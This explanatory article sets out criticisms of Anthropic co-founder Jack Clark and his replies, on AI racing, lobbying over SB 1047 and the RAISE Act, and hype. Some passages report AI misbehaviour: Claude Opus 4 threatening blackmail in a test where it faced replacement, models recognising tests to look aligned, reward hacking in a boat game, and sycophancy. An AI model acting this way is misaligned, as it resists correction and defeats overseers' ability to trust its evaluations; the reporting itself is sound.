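# Criticisms of Jack Clark from AI safety advocates, accelerationists and ethics critics, and his replies

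## Who Jack Clark is and what he says about AI

Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, and for years he ran its policy work. Anthropic is a frontier lab, one of the companies that train the most capable AI models; OpenAI and Google DeepMind are two others. Clark says publicly that the technology he helps build frightens him. Some of his critics share the fear and say he makes the danger worse. Others say he exaggerates the danger, or uses fear of it to win rules that suit his company.

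### Career

Clark began as a journalist. After a degree in English literature and creative writing, he wrote about data centres and supercomputers for *The Register*, a British technology news site, and moved to Bloomberg in 2014, according to *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中AI* (2026), a profile on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. He left Bloomberg in August 2016. On 2 August, he wrote to his colleague Joe Weisenthal, "AI is more important than anything else." Weisenthal later read the message out on his podcast, and The Transcript Desk transcribed it in *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier* (2026).

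Clark joined OpenAI when it was a non-profit less than a year old. He worked on strategy, communications and policy there, became policy director, and took part in the 2019 decision to release the language model GPT-2 in stages. In 2016 he started Import AI, a newsletter on AI research that he still writes and where he also publishes his speeches. *Import AI 482* describes, among other things, a Chinese benchmark for programming Huawei's chips.

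In December 2020 Dario Amodei, a senior colleague of Clark's at OpenAI, told staff in an online meeting that he, Clark and five others were leaving to found a new lab. The group had fallen out with management over how to open OpenAI's models to the public. According to Huxiu, Clark later explained that if he had stayed, he would have spent half his time arguing. The new lab, Anthropic, started in 2021 with Amodei as chief executive.

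SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) reported that on 11 March 2026 the company set up the Anthropic Institute under Clark's leadership and made him head of public benefit. The Institute took over three research teams: one stress-tests models for dangerous abilities, one studies how people use AI, and one tracks its effects on jobs and the economy. In the same announcement, Anthropic named Sarah Heck head of public policy, in charge of its positions on model safety, transparency and export controls.

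Some press accounts since then have been out of date. To Vima, carrying a *Wall Street Journal* article, still called Clark head of policy in June 2026, and 6abc's *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control* named his colleague Marina Favaro as the Institute's leader. Anthropic's own announcement is the more reliable source. The date matters for judging his critics because Clark led Anthropic's lobbying before March 2026. Heck has held that post since then, and Clark answers for the later lobbying as a co-founder.

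### "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear"

In October 2025 Clark spoke at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley, California, and afterwards posted the text in *Import AI 431* (Clark, 2025). David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, attacked the speech within days. The speech is still the main source for Clark's reasons for being afraid.

He opened by recalling that as a child he saw shapes in his dark bedroom and feared they were creatures, until he turned on the light and found a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, people turn on the light and the creatures are there. Many would like to believe AI is only a pile of clothes, he said, and some spend "tremendous amounts of money" to persuade everyone that it is an ordinary tool. Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and said people can learn to live with it only if they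 first admit what it is.

He based this partly on his own experience. He described himself as a sceptic by temperament, but said ten years of results had worn him down. In 2012 a neural network beat its competitors at recognising images because its makers had used more data and computing power than anyone before. A Go program then beat the world's best player, and OpenAI's first language models followed. Each time, more computation brought abilities that few had predicted, and he saw no technical obstacle ahead. He cited spending on infrastructure to train AI as a sign that other labs agreed. It came to tens of billions of dollars in 2025 and was expected to reach hundreds of billions the year after.

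Clark uses "optimism" in the title mainly as a forecast about capability. In his usage, a technology pessimist thinks that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people in all areas) is impossible, and an optimist thinks that someone can build it, perhaps soon. He added that he was also hopeful about alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people want, but that success was not certain.

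He then said that AI is "more akin to something grown than something made". Engineers set the starting conditions and supply data and computing power, and the result is too complicated for anyone to have designed. They learn what it can do by testing it afterwards. Tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released the month before, showed a jump in signs of situational awareness. The model sometimes behaved as though it knew it was a tool. Clark compared this to a hammer coming off the factory line and saying that it is a hammer.

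To explain his fear of AI, Clark returned to an example from December 2016, when he and Amodei published a blog post at OpenAI about a program they had trained to play a boat-racing video game. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score. The designers wanted it to win races, but the program got a higher score by steering the boat to the middle of the course and through a barrel worth many points, then turning hard, hitting some walls and catching fire on the way back to the barrel. It repeated this indefinitely and never finished the race. Clark said a language model is no different when its training rewards something that merely correlates with being helpful.

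The boat example supports a limited but important point, that a system can score very well while failing to do what its makers intended. It doesn't show that chatbots fail in the same way, and Clark's own evidence for that was an anecdote. He has a friend who has manic episodes and announces plans to sell everything and leave the state. Clark tells him to sleep on it, whereas a chatbot might tell him he is absolutely right. Clark gives better evidence later in the same newsletter, where he summarizes a study by researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. They tested 11 leading models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone.

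Clark then turned to AI that helps to make AI. He said that AI had been useless for AI development a few years earlier, had later sped programmers up a little, and by October 2025 was improving "bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy and agency". This was not yet recursive self-improvement, he said, in which AI systems design more capable successors, which then do the same. He argued that a system that helps design its successor while growing more self-aware will eventually start to think about how it would like to be designed. He said no system does this today, but he could not rule it out for the future.

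In a preamble to the published text, Clark reported a discussion after the speech about whether his case needs AI to be truly sentient, as that step seems to imply. He replied that this is "not load-bearing at all". Situational awareness worries him as a symptom of something complicated inside the system that nobody can fully explain or predict, and his policy ideas are the same whether the system is self-aware or only acting as if it were. The objection that computers feel nothing therefore leaves most of his argument intact. That includes the passage about successors, if "want" is read as describing behaviour, meaning that a system might steer the design of the next one in a direction its makers did not choose.

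Clark ended the speech with requests that were modest compared with its imagery. He wanted the labs to listen more to others, including labour groups and religious leaders, and the public to make demands of the labs. He said people anxious about jobs should force the labs to share economic data, those anxious about children's safety or mental health should force them to monitor for harm and publish what they find, and those anxious about misaligned systems should force them to give details. He did not ask anyone to slow down. He expected a crisis of some kind and wanted systems for disclosure to be in place before it came.

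### From disclosure to a brake pedal

That changed in 2026, when Clark gave a lecture at Oxford on 20 May, which he posted in *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026). *Notes from Jack Clark's Lecture at Oxford* (softanimalsiyer, 2026), a listener's account, reports that he expected recursive self-improvement by 2028 and that someone at the door was handing out leaflets for Pause AI, a group that campaigns to halt frontier development.

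Two weeks later, on 4 June, Clark and Favaro published a post on Anthropic's site with internal data on how fast its models were improving. In a passage quoted by Scientific American, they wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work at the frontier, so that society and alignment research could catch up. Clark told the BBC that the industry has "a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal", according to The News International's *Anthropic’s Jack Clark calls for ability to slow down AI progression* (2026). According to the same article, Claude had written about 80% of the code behind Claude, and Clark thought it quite possible that the figure would reach 100% within two years. In The Interview's *Jack Clark, Anthropic co-founder* (2026), he imagined a world that uses such a brake to pause research on AI itself while keeping the benefits for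 biology and medicine.

Headline writers presented this as a demand to stop. The headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, describes Anthropic as urging a global pause. Clark and Favaro had asked only for the ability to pause, and they made any actual slowdown conditional on agreement among several labs in several countries. Neither Anthropic nor any of its main rivals committed to pausing its own research. At the time, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and private investors valued it at nearly a trillion dollars.

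By September, others were also calling for a slowdown. Amodei published an essay asking AI firms to slow the rollout of more powerful tools, and *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that the heads of other large AI companies were joining the call. *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, 2026) reported that Clark used that phrase on American public radio three days after the essay to describe the difficulty of slowing down. In a collective action problem, everyone would gain if all held back, but no one gains by holding back alone.

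### The lecture in Bangkok

On 17 October 2026 Clark gave the Per Jacobsson Lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok. He told an audience of economists and finance officials that the singularity had begun, and posted the text two days later in *Import AI 477* (Clark 2026). The term comes from science fiction and futurism. Clark took it from the writer Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 described a time when intelligence greater than human drives progress and "a new reality rules". Clark has since defined it as the period in which science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of the results. This condition is easier to meet than Vinge's, because a large enough number of correct proofs that nobody has had time to understand would partly meet it.

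His evidence came mostly from tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions from many academic fields, the best AI score rose from 8% in January 2025 to 67.7%. On FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, it rose from 2% to 94% in about two years. Clark also described a test of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first scored in the high eighties, but when the physicists rechecked the answers marked wrong, they found that several of the errors were their own. The final score was 49 out of 50. His evidence on economics was weaker. Anthropic's modelling projects that the American economy will reach 44 trillion dollars by 2030, but only if AI can do a broad range of tasks unaided and businesses adopt it quickly.

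Much of the lecture was about benefits. Clark asked his listeners to imagine the world's roughly ten million scientists directing a billion virtual ones. He urged governments to build laboratories and robotics capacity, as he had spent ten years urging them to build data centres and power supply. But he urged caution about AI that does AI research. He said labs like Anthropic must decide how closely to oversee it, that without great care "we could lose control of the technology", and that rules would probably be necessary. He also called for "unusual and serious rules for this technology and the companies building it", and for going slowly on the technology itself. He did not say where construction should stop. A critic could fairly ask how a government can both build data centres and go slowly on AI, since data centres supply the computing power that makes AI more capable.

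Clark also wrote in the newsletter's previous issue that full recursive self-improvement was now more likely to become possible in 2027. He had earlier favoured 2028. His critics start from the double role he acknowledged in his introduction to the Bangkok text, where he described himself as both a narrator of what is happening in AI and a principal agent behind it, and said he was trying "to be clear about my own culpability".

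### The critics and their charges

Clark once warned policymakers that the experts they consult will contradict one another: some will call AI bullshit, some will call it a very big deal that government should leave alone, and some will say it is likely to kill everyone. His critics fall into similar groups.

Safety advocates think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and want governments or labs to slow, regulate or stop its development. Accelerationists want AI to advance fast and see most safety regulation as harmful. Ethics critics care most about AI's present harms and the power of corporations, and they distrust talk of superhuman machines. Clark's sketch does not quite fit this last group, because a person can think AI does serious damage now and still regard the singularity as marketing.

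Clark's critics make three charges, one of which is racing. Safety advocates say that Anthropic, which Clark helps to build, fuels an AI race by competing at the frontier, with each lab or country speeding up because it fears that others will get ahead. They often criticize the company more than Clark himself, as did the researcher in *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), who quit Anthropic in alarm after three years.

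Safety advocates and accelerationists both criticize Clark's lobbying over AI rules. Safety advocates say that he and Anthropic have worked to weaken laws that his own warnings would justify. Accelerationists say the company wants too much regulation, and they suspect regulatory capture, in which a firm or industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests instead of the public's.

Ethics critics and accelerationists both accuse Clark of hype, meaning that he exaggerates what AI can do, including how dangerous it is, and they usually suggest a motive. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic has built its brand on being the responsible lab, so warnings help sell it. Clark answered that his aim had always been to "tell the whole story", including both risks and abundance.

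These charges do not form a single case against Clark. If his warnings are hype, the race he is accused of speeding up is less dangerous, so a safety advocate who accuses him of racing has to assume he is broadly right about the danger. The accusation of regulatory capture fits either view, since a company can profit from a rule against a hazard whether or not the hazard is real.

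## The charge that he speeds up a race he calls dangerous

The safety advocates' argument that Clark speeds up the race has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Clark thinks that advanced AI could end in catastrophe.
2. A strong lab at the frontier makes its rivals go faster.
3. Clark could stop building AI, or campaign for a halt.
4. His work therefore adds to the danger he describes.

The claims about Clark's beliefs and options concern him personally, while the claim about rivals concerns Anthropic. Most of the evidence for that claim comes from the company's conduct, for which Clark shares responsibility as a co-founder.

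### How likely Clark thinks catastrophe is

Clark is more cautious about predicting extinction than his speeches might suggest. In June 2026 Joe Weisenthal asked him on Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast whether he thought there was a reasonable probability that a misaligned AI would kill every human. "No—but there's a big 'but,'" he replied, according to The Transcript Desk's transcript, adding that the world needs a way to slow or pause development if the evidence calls for it. He agreed that part of his work was to prevent this. He said his main worry was that people would handle AI so badly that they lost most of its benefits, as he thinks happened with nuclear power.

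A fair reply to this charge is that Clark thinks a catastrophe is possible but not likely enough to rule out building AI. Safety advocates answer that even a small chance is too much when everyone would bear the loss and few people have agreed to the risk.

His test for when to stop is also open to doubt. He told Weisenthal he would be alarmed if bad behaviour in laboratory tests, such as attempted blackmail, became a hundred times more common with each new system. In the same conversation he agreed that models sometimes recognize a test and give answers that make them look better aligned. The tests might therefore miss a real increase.

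### Whether Anthropic makes its rivals go faster

There is plenty of evidence that Anthropic itself is speeding up. In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic post, Clark and Favaro reported that a typical engineer at the company was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though they warned that this overstated the real gain in productivity. They also described a standard exercise in which Claude speeds up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. In November 2026, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* reported one group's finding that the company was developing AI twice as quickly as the year before.

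None of these figures measures how rivals responded. Critics infer that when a lab sees a better model from Anthropic, it spends more and tests less because it stands to lose customers and investors. One objection is that OpenAI, Google and the Chinese labs had their own reasons to race and would have done so without Anthropic. Critics can reply that their charge holds even if Anthropic only made the race somewhat faster. That is plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown.

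Clark has also openly encouraged a race between countries. On 25 June 2025 he told the House of Representatives' committee on the Chinese Communist Party that the United States could win the race to build powerful AI, which he thought might be possible by late 2026 or early 2027 (Clark 2025, *Testimony of Jack Clark*). He called winning "necessary but not sufficient", because the country also had to get safety right. He asked for tighter export controls on advanced chips, more federal testing of models and faster adoption of AI by government agencies. He also said America would need 50 gigawatts of new generating capacity by 2027.

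He told the committee about an experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 the role of an assistant at a fictional company and let it read emails implying that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Clark said models from every major lab behaved in similar ways. He also cited a test of 24 expert questions about biological weapons, in which the latest version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 refused to answer four, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12.

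The refusal figures support his view that it matters who builds the leading models, but not his further claim about accidents, that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China". Refusals concern misuse by people, and the blackmail he described came from an American model.

His requests would also have opposing effects on the race. Export controls slow a competitor, and a safety advocate might welcome the extra time, but new power stations speed up AI development in the country that builds them. A critic could add that telling Congress America must prevail makes it harder to get China to agree to a slowdown, and a year later Clark said that any real slowdown would need labs in several countries.

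Clark still makes the argument about China. On Odd Lots he said the country was six to 12 months behind, probably closer to 12, and that losing to it would mean losing a huge share of the future world economy.

### The race to the top

Anthropic answers with a theory that Amodei calls the "race to the top", in which a safety-minded lab at the frontier pushes its rivals to raise their standards. He defended it in October 2026 in a long reply to Nathan Calvin, a safety advocate who had listed nine things the company had done. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, set out both men's lists.

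Calvin's list included a team designing Anthropic's own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, and heavy internal use of computing power to speed up AI research. He also cited an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei described the chips, the deals and the research computing as ordinary business that predated the company's support for slowing down. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled three of the nine matters better, including the comment about second place.

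He then listed decisions of the past year that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer, including strict filters on biological questions and a contribution of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control. Amodei argued that the race to the top works far better when the company attempting it is at the frontier.

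There is some evidence that rivals follow Anthropic's lead. Clark noted in his testimony that every American frontier lab had published a policy for testing its models for dangerous abilities, and that Anthropic had published the first, in 2023. But Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI recently stopped supporting export controls, while Anthropic still backs them.

Amodei's list shows that Anthropic sometimes gives up money for safety. To answer the critics, he would also have to show that these sacrifices outweigh the company's effect on the pace of the race. A rival can copy Anthropic's safeguards and still hurry to match its models, so the race to the top and the race that critics complain of can both be real. Mowshowitz took a middle position, saying that a lab can be the best of the alternatives and still "insufficient to meet the moment".

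### Why private firms should build it at all

In March 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson put a more basic objection to Clark in *What Is Anthropic Thinking?* (Thompson, 2026). He pointed out that Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. American law forbids private companies to build nuclear weapons. Thompson asked why private firms should be allowed to build AI for profit if it is like a nuclear weapon.

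Clark replied that AI is like everything, and compared it to a factory that makes cars, micro scooters, animals and nuclear weapons all at once. He said society has to work out how to govern such factories and what to do with their products. Earlier technologies were simpler, he said, because particular industries built them for particular purposes.

Thompson asked again why the nuclear comparison, which people at AI companies use to argue for export controls and international cooperation, does not apply to private ownership. Clark described Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the American agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile, to test AI models' knowledge of nuclear technology. He said a company should find the uses it ought not to release and work with government to remove them. Thompson suggested that the comparison holds only for the parts of AI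 that resemble nuclear weapons. Clark did not dispute this, and added that some dangerous abilities, such as those in biology, are also valuable, and that the people who can use them need controlled access.

Thompson had asked who should own the factory, but Clark explained how to control what comes out of it and never gave a reason for preferring private owners. He said only that society would have to reckon with the technology coming from the private sector. His remedy of removing knowledge of nuclear weapons from a model also does not prevent a system from escaping its developer's control. He might have argued that most uses of AI are ordinary and that a government monopoly would concentrate too much power. Those arguments would justify letting private firms sell office software, but they would not settle who should build the most capable systems.

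### Why one lab does not stop alone

Clark's main reply to the demand that he stop is that slowing AI is a collective action problem, as he told NPR in September 2026. He and Favaro had set out the reasoning in Anthropic's June post. They wrote that an effective slowdown would probably be good, but one that only let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. A single lab could pause immediately, but they thought this would mostly change which lab was in front.

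In a made-up example of the problem, two equally strong labs each decide whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, they spend heavily, split the market and get 1 each.

Suppose at first that racing carries no risk of catastrophe. A lab then does better by racing whatever it expects its rival to do. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both labs therefore race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if they had both held back.

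Many of Clark's critics believe that if a lab wins the race, everyone will probably die, including the people at that lab. To reflect this, the example can assign both labs a payoff of −10 in a catastrophe, even if one of them held back. A lab that races alone with a 50% chance of catastrophe then has an expected payoff of half of 5 plus half of −10, or −2.5. The table gives one lab's expected payoff under four assumptions, and all the numbers are invented.

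| Chance of catastrophe | Rival holds back, lab holds back | Rival holds back, lab races | Rival races, lab holds back | Rival races, lab races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 5% if either or both race | 3 | 4.25 | −0.5 | 0.45 |
| 50% if either or both race | 3 | −2.5 | −5 | −4.5 |
| 50% if one races, 80% if both do | 3 | −2.5 | −5 | −7.8 |

At 5%, each lab still does better by racing, whatever the other does. At 50%, a lab should hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same. If it expects the rival to race, it should race too, because catastrophe is equally likely either way and racing at least gets it a share if all goes well. Trust and inspection therefore matter a great deal at 50%.

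If a second racer raises the chance of catastrophe from 50% to 80%, each lab should hold back regardless of what the other does, and the collective action problem disappears. With these payoffs, the same is true if the chance rises to anything above about 55%.

Clark and his critics therefore disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and how much one more lab adds to the chance. If the race to the top works, a careful lab lowers the chance by joining. Clark's case is also stronger because the real race has more than two labs, so each may add less to the danger than in the example. His critics can reply that a lab that profits from racing has a motive to underestimate the danger.

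Weisenthal raised a game of this kind on Odd Lots. Clark doubted that safety and speed conflict much. He said people can buy cars that are both fast and safe, and that Tesla makes a lot of money from them. The comparison works for reliability, which customers notice and pay for, but less well for catastrophe, which harms people who never bought the product. It also doesn't explain why slowing down should be a collective action problem, unless careful testing attracts customers and delay drives them away. After the interview, Weisenthal said he still wondered whether a lab that cared less about safety would reach advanced abilities sooner.

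### The offer to pause if others do

The June proposal followed from this reasoning. In Anthropic's post, Clark and Favaro wrote that they expected the company would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so, but they did not commit the company to it. The labs would have to stop under the same conditions, check on one another, and agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

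The post described several obstacles. Training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and use general-purpose equipment, and a lab that cheats could inherit the lead. Governments have verified arms agreements before, as with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but the post said such verification systems took decades to build and AI would not allow that much time. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis also called the plan an extremely complex form of arms control.

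Safety advocates can answer that these difficulties are a reason to campaign harder, and that Anthropic gives up nothing under a conditional offer until its rivals accept. A pause by Anthropic alone might also gain some time. If it leads by two months, the frontier would not advance for about two months while the next lab caught up.

Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 lab employees signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI if that ever became necessary. They did not call for a halt. The signatories included Amodei, several of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

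### The dropped commitments and the MisAnthropic Statement

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, once committed the company to slow or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Anthropic dropped those commitments in February 2026. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

The change fits Clark's view that pausing alone achieves little. It also weakens the race to the top, because the company hopes other labs will copy its standards, and they may now copy looser ones. The critics of the change blame the company and do not say what part Clark played.

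The dropped commitments became part of a public campaign that November. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organized a joint statement, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, and released it a day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories say the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accuse it of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urge readers to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

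The signatories come from camps that usually oppose one another. They include two safety advocates, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the founder of PauseAI. Guillaume Verdon, who founded an accelerationist movement under the name Beff Jezos, also signed. So did Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who campaigns against the ideas behind much of the talk about superintelligence. Other signatories include Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award in computer science, and Oliver Hart, a Nobel laureate in economics. The text does not mention Clark.

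This coalition was possible because the statement says that Anthropic warns of a loss of control, but not whether the warning is correct. An accelerationist can sign because he thinks the company is hypocritical, and a safety advocate because he thinks it is dangerous. The statement is good evidence that people with very different views distrust Anthropic, but weak evidence that Anthropic speeds up its rivals, since the signatories did not have to believe that.

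Twelve days later Anthropic did hold back on its own. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei announced the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. It was also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work. He proposed that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one, and said Anthropic would try a 14-day version itself. The company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, so investors did not treat a short delay as a serious loss.

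Amodei still called a complete pause unrealistic and undesirable. In June, Clark and Favaro had raised mostly practical objections, about who would join a pause and how anyone could verify it.

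## The charges that his lobbying weakens safety law or captures it

If Clark is right that one lab achieves little by holding back alone, the obvious remedy is a law that binds every lab. Clark ran Anthropic's policy work while American states were writing the first such laws. Safety advocates and accelerationists both attack that work, citing some of the same bills.

### Complaints from 2024 and early 2025

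At a forum on AI and security in May 2024, Senator Cory Booker asked Clark an open question about policy. Clark talked mostly about getting the government to use AI and said that "the greatest risk is us not using it". He wanted tests to catch dangers to national security, but thought existing law could mostly deal with the rest. A safety advocate complained afterwards that Clark had said nothing about misaligned AI or extinction, though he had every chance to. The complaint is fair about that answer, but Clark did raise the subject in Washington a year later, when he told a House committee about Claude's attempts at blackmail.

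Critics have more evidence on SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols and let the state sue them for inadequate precautions before anyone was harmed. In a letter on the bill, Anthropic asked legislators to drop most of that power and concentrate on "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes". It also opposed creating a state agency to set and enforce standards. The company argued that nobody yet knew the best practices. Its own safety policy was less than a year old, and staff had found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

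That is a reasonable argument against fixing detailed rules too early. But the threat of a lawsuit deters a company only up to what it can pay, and doesn't deter it at all if the catastrophe would kill the people who would sue. Anthropic's proposal therefore suited moderate harms better than the catastrophes the company warned about.

According to Mowshowitz in *AI #138 Part 2* (2025), Anthropic wrote about the bill in mildly favourable terms after legislators changed it, but did not endorse it. The governor vetoed it. Mikhail Samin, a safety advocate who has written at length against Anthropic, says the company tried to kill the bill. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, called that false and said the company had wanted to turn a strong bill with no chance into a weaker one with some chance. Both men described the company's conduct, and neither showed what Clark himself did.

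Samin also attacked an essay that Clark published in 2025 about what to do if powerful AI was only a year or two away. Clark listed policies he had supported because they would be useful whenever powerful AI came, such as independent testing of models and better security at the labs, but wrote that they would "almost certainly not" be enough if it came by 2027. He then discussed more drastic measures and the drawbacks of each if the forecast was wrong. Warning loudly about a particular misuse, for example, could persuade policymakers, but they might stop listening if the misuse never happened.

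Samin quoted from the part about costs and said Anthropic was opposing regulation because it might slow technological progress. Another commenter quoted the surrounding text and replied that Clark seemed to be arguing for taking the drastic measures more seriously. The commenter was right about the passage, but Samin could still object that Clark ended by calling for a larger conversation and did not back any of the measures.

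### The RAISE Act dispute

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The bill required the largest developers to write and follow safety protocols, and barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The text published by the State Senate defines critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a developer's model causes or materially enables in certain ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

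The bill still needed Governor Kathy Hochul's signature, and lobbyists tried to stop her from signing it. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* (2025) reported that two industry groups had called for a veto. One of them, the Chamber of Progress, said the bill would "be an eviction notice" for New York's AI startups.

Clark posted a thread about the bill on X, saying that Anthropic had given feedback and that the bill had improved, but that he still had concerns. He did not ask for a veto. Alex Bores, the Assembly member who sponsored the bill, replied that much of the thread was "misleading and/or inflammatory".

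Clark's broadest objection was that some key definitions were so wide or unclear that a company would not know how to comply. He cited "safety incident", which developers had to report within 72 hours, and said the rule could produce a flood of needless reports that distracted from real problems. Bores answered that financial firms already report cyber incidents on the same schedule and that the first report could be short.

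His answer deals with the deadline better than with the definition. According to the law firm Willkie (2025), a safety incident was either a known case of critical harm or an event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" of it. Clark had a point, because the wording sets no minimum for the increase.

Clark also said that a company might get no chance to correct a deficient safety plan before the state acted. Bores thought a chance to correct violations, combined with enforcement by the attorney general, would make the law "effectively toothless". A company could ignore the rules until the state noticed and then comply without penalty. Clark's worry makes more sense for paperwork than for a decision to release a dangerous model, because nobody can recall a model once others have copied it.

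The most bitter exchange was about fines. Clark wrote that the state could apparently impose multi-million-dollar fines for "minor, technical violations", and that this was "a real risk to smaller companies". Bores called this scaremongering. He said an army of lobbyists was already describing the bill as a burden on startups, although it applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million on computing power to train their models. He added that courts usually reserve maximum fines for severe violations.

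The bill's text mostly supports Bores. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) explains that the bill covered only a "large developer", which had to have trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing power to train such models. A smaller model trained using a frontier model, through a method called distillation, also counted as a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. A small company could therefore have owned a frontier model, but the bill would not have covered the company until its total spending passed $100 million, which would take about 20 distilled models at about $5 million each.

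The bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones. It set no minimum, and the amount depended on severity. A court could in theory have fined a company millions for a small lapse, but the link to severity was a reason to fine it less.

Clark's claim was misleading, whatever he meant by "smaller". On a charitable reading, he meant companies that raise $100 million from investors, spend it on training and have almost no revenue. A $10 million fine would hurt such a company far more than it would hurt Google. But he did not explain this, and lobbyists were telling New Yorkers at the time that the bill would drive out startups. Most readers would have taken him to be saying the same.

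### Samin's accusation and the replies

In November 2025 Samin wrote that Clark had "publicly lied" about the RAISE Act. He argued that the $100 million threshold excluded all but a handful of frontier labs and that Clark would have known this. Clark probably did know, since Anthropic had commented on the bill. But the statement was a lie only if he also meant companies below the threshold, and Samin's only evidence of that was the wording.

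The accusation was part of a long indictment of Anthropic's leaders. Samin also wrote that in December 2024 Clark had pressed Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, for federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Samin withheld his sources to protect them. One commenter replied that nobody could judge the claim without context, because Obernolte might already have been planning preemption when Clark spoke to him.

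Clark says openly that he would prefer a single national rule, so a private conversation about preemption would not be surprising. It would matter much more if he had wanted Congress to cancel state laws without passing a federal law. Anthropic publicly opposed that in 2025, and Mowshowitz says it lobbied that year against a proposed moratorium on state AI laws.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, agreed that Samin had collected evidence of "various shady things" and that someone should put it in one place. But he thought the essay was aimed more at lowering trust in Anthropic than at understanding the company. He called "untrustworthy" too vague a verdict and wanted Samin to compare Anthropic with other labs or with some clear standard. He also asked how much of the gap between Anthropic's words and actions came from deceit and how much from leaders changing their minds. Hatfield-Dodds said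 that several of the claims came from people he knew had lied about Anthropic before. Other commenters defended Samin, saying it is naive to take any company's statements at face value and that broken commitments matter whatever the motive.

These objections weaken the parts of the essay that rest on anonymous sources or guesses about motive, but not its criticism of the RAISE Act thread, because anyone can compare the thread with the bill.

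Anthropic's earlier position provides a standard of the kind Ngo wanted. In July 2023 Amodei told a Senate hearing that the law should require testing and audits of models at regular points during training. In his RAISE thread two years later, Clark wrote that state bills should be "narrowly focused on transparency and not overly prescriptive". Such a law makes a company publish its safety practices but doesn't require it to pass a test. Anthropic was asking less of state law in 2025 than Amodei had asked of Congress in 2023, although its models had become much more capable. Clark could say that strict rules belong in federal law, but as long as Congress passes none, companies face only the weaker state rules.

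### How the RAISE Act became law

Between the June dispute and Hochul's decision, California passed SB 53, which requires frontier labs to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* (2025).

Hochul then first proposed rewriting New York's RAISE Act to copy the California law almost word for word, and legislators won back only a handful of stronger terms, City & State (2025) reported. She signed the act on 19 December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) lists the agreed changes, which take effect on 1 January 2027, and *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* gives the new fines.

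| | Bill of June 2025 | Law with the agreed amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers | Over $100 million spent on computing power to train frontier models | Over $500 million in revenue |
| Highest fine, first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
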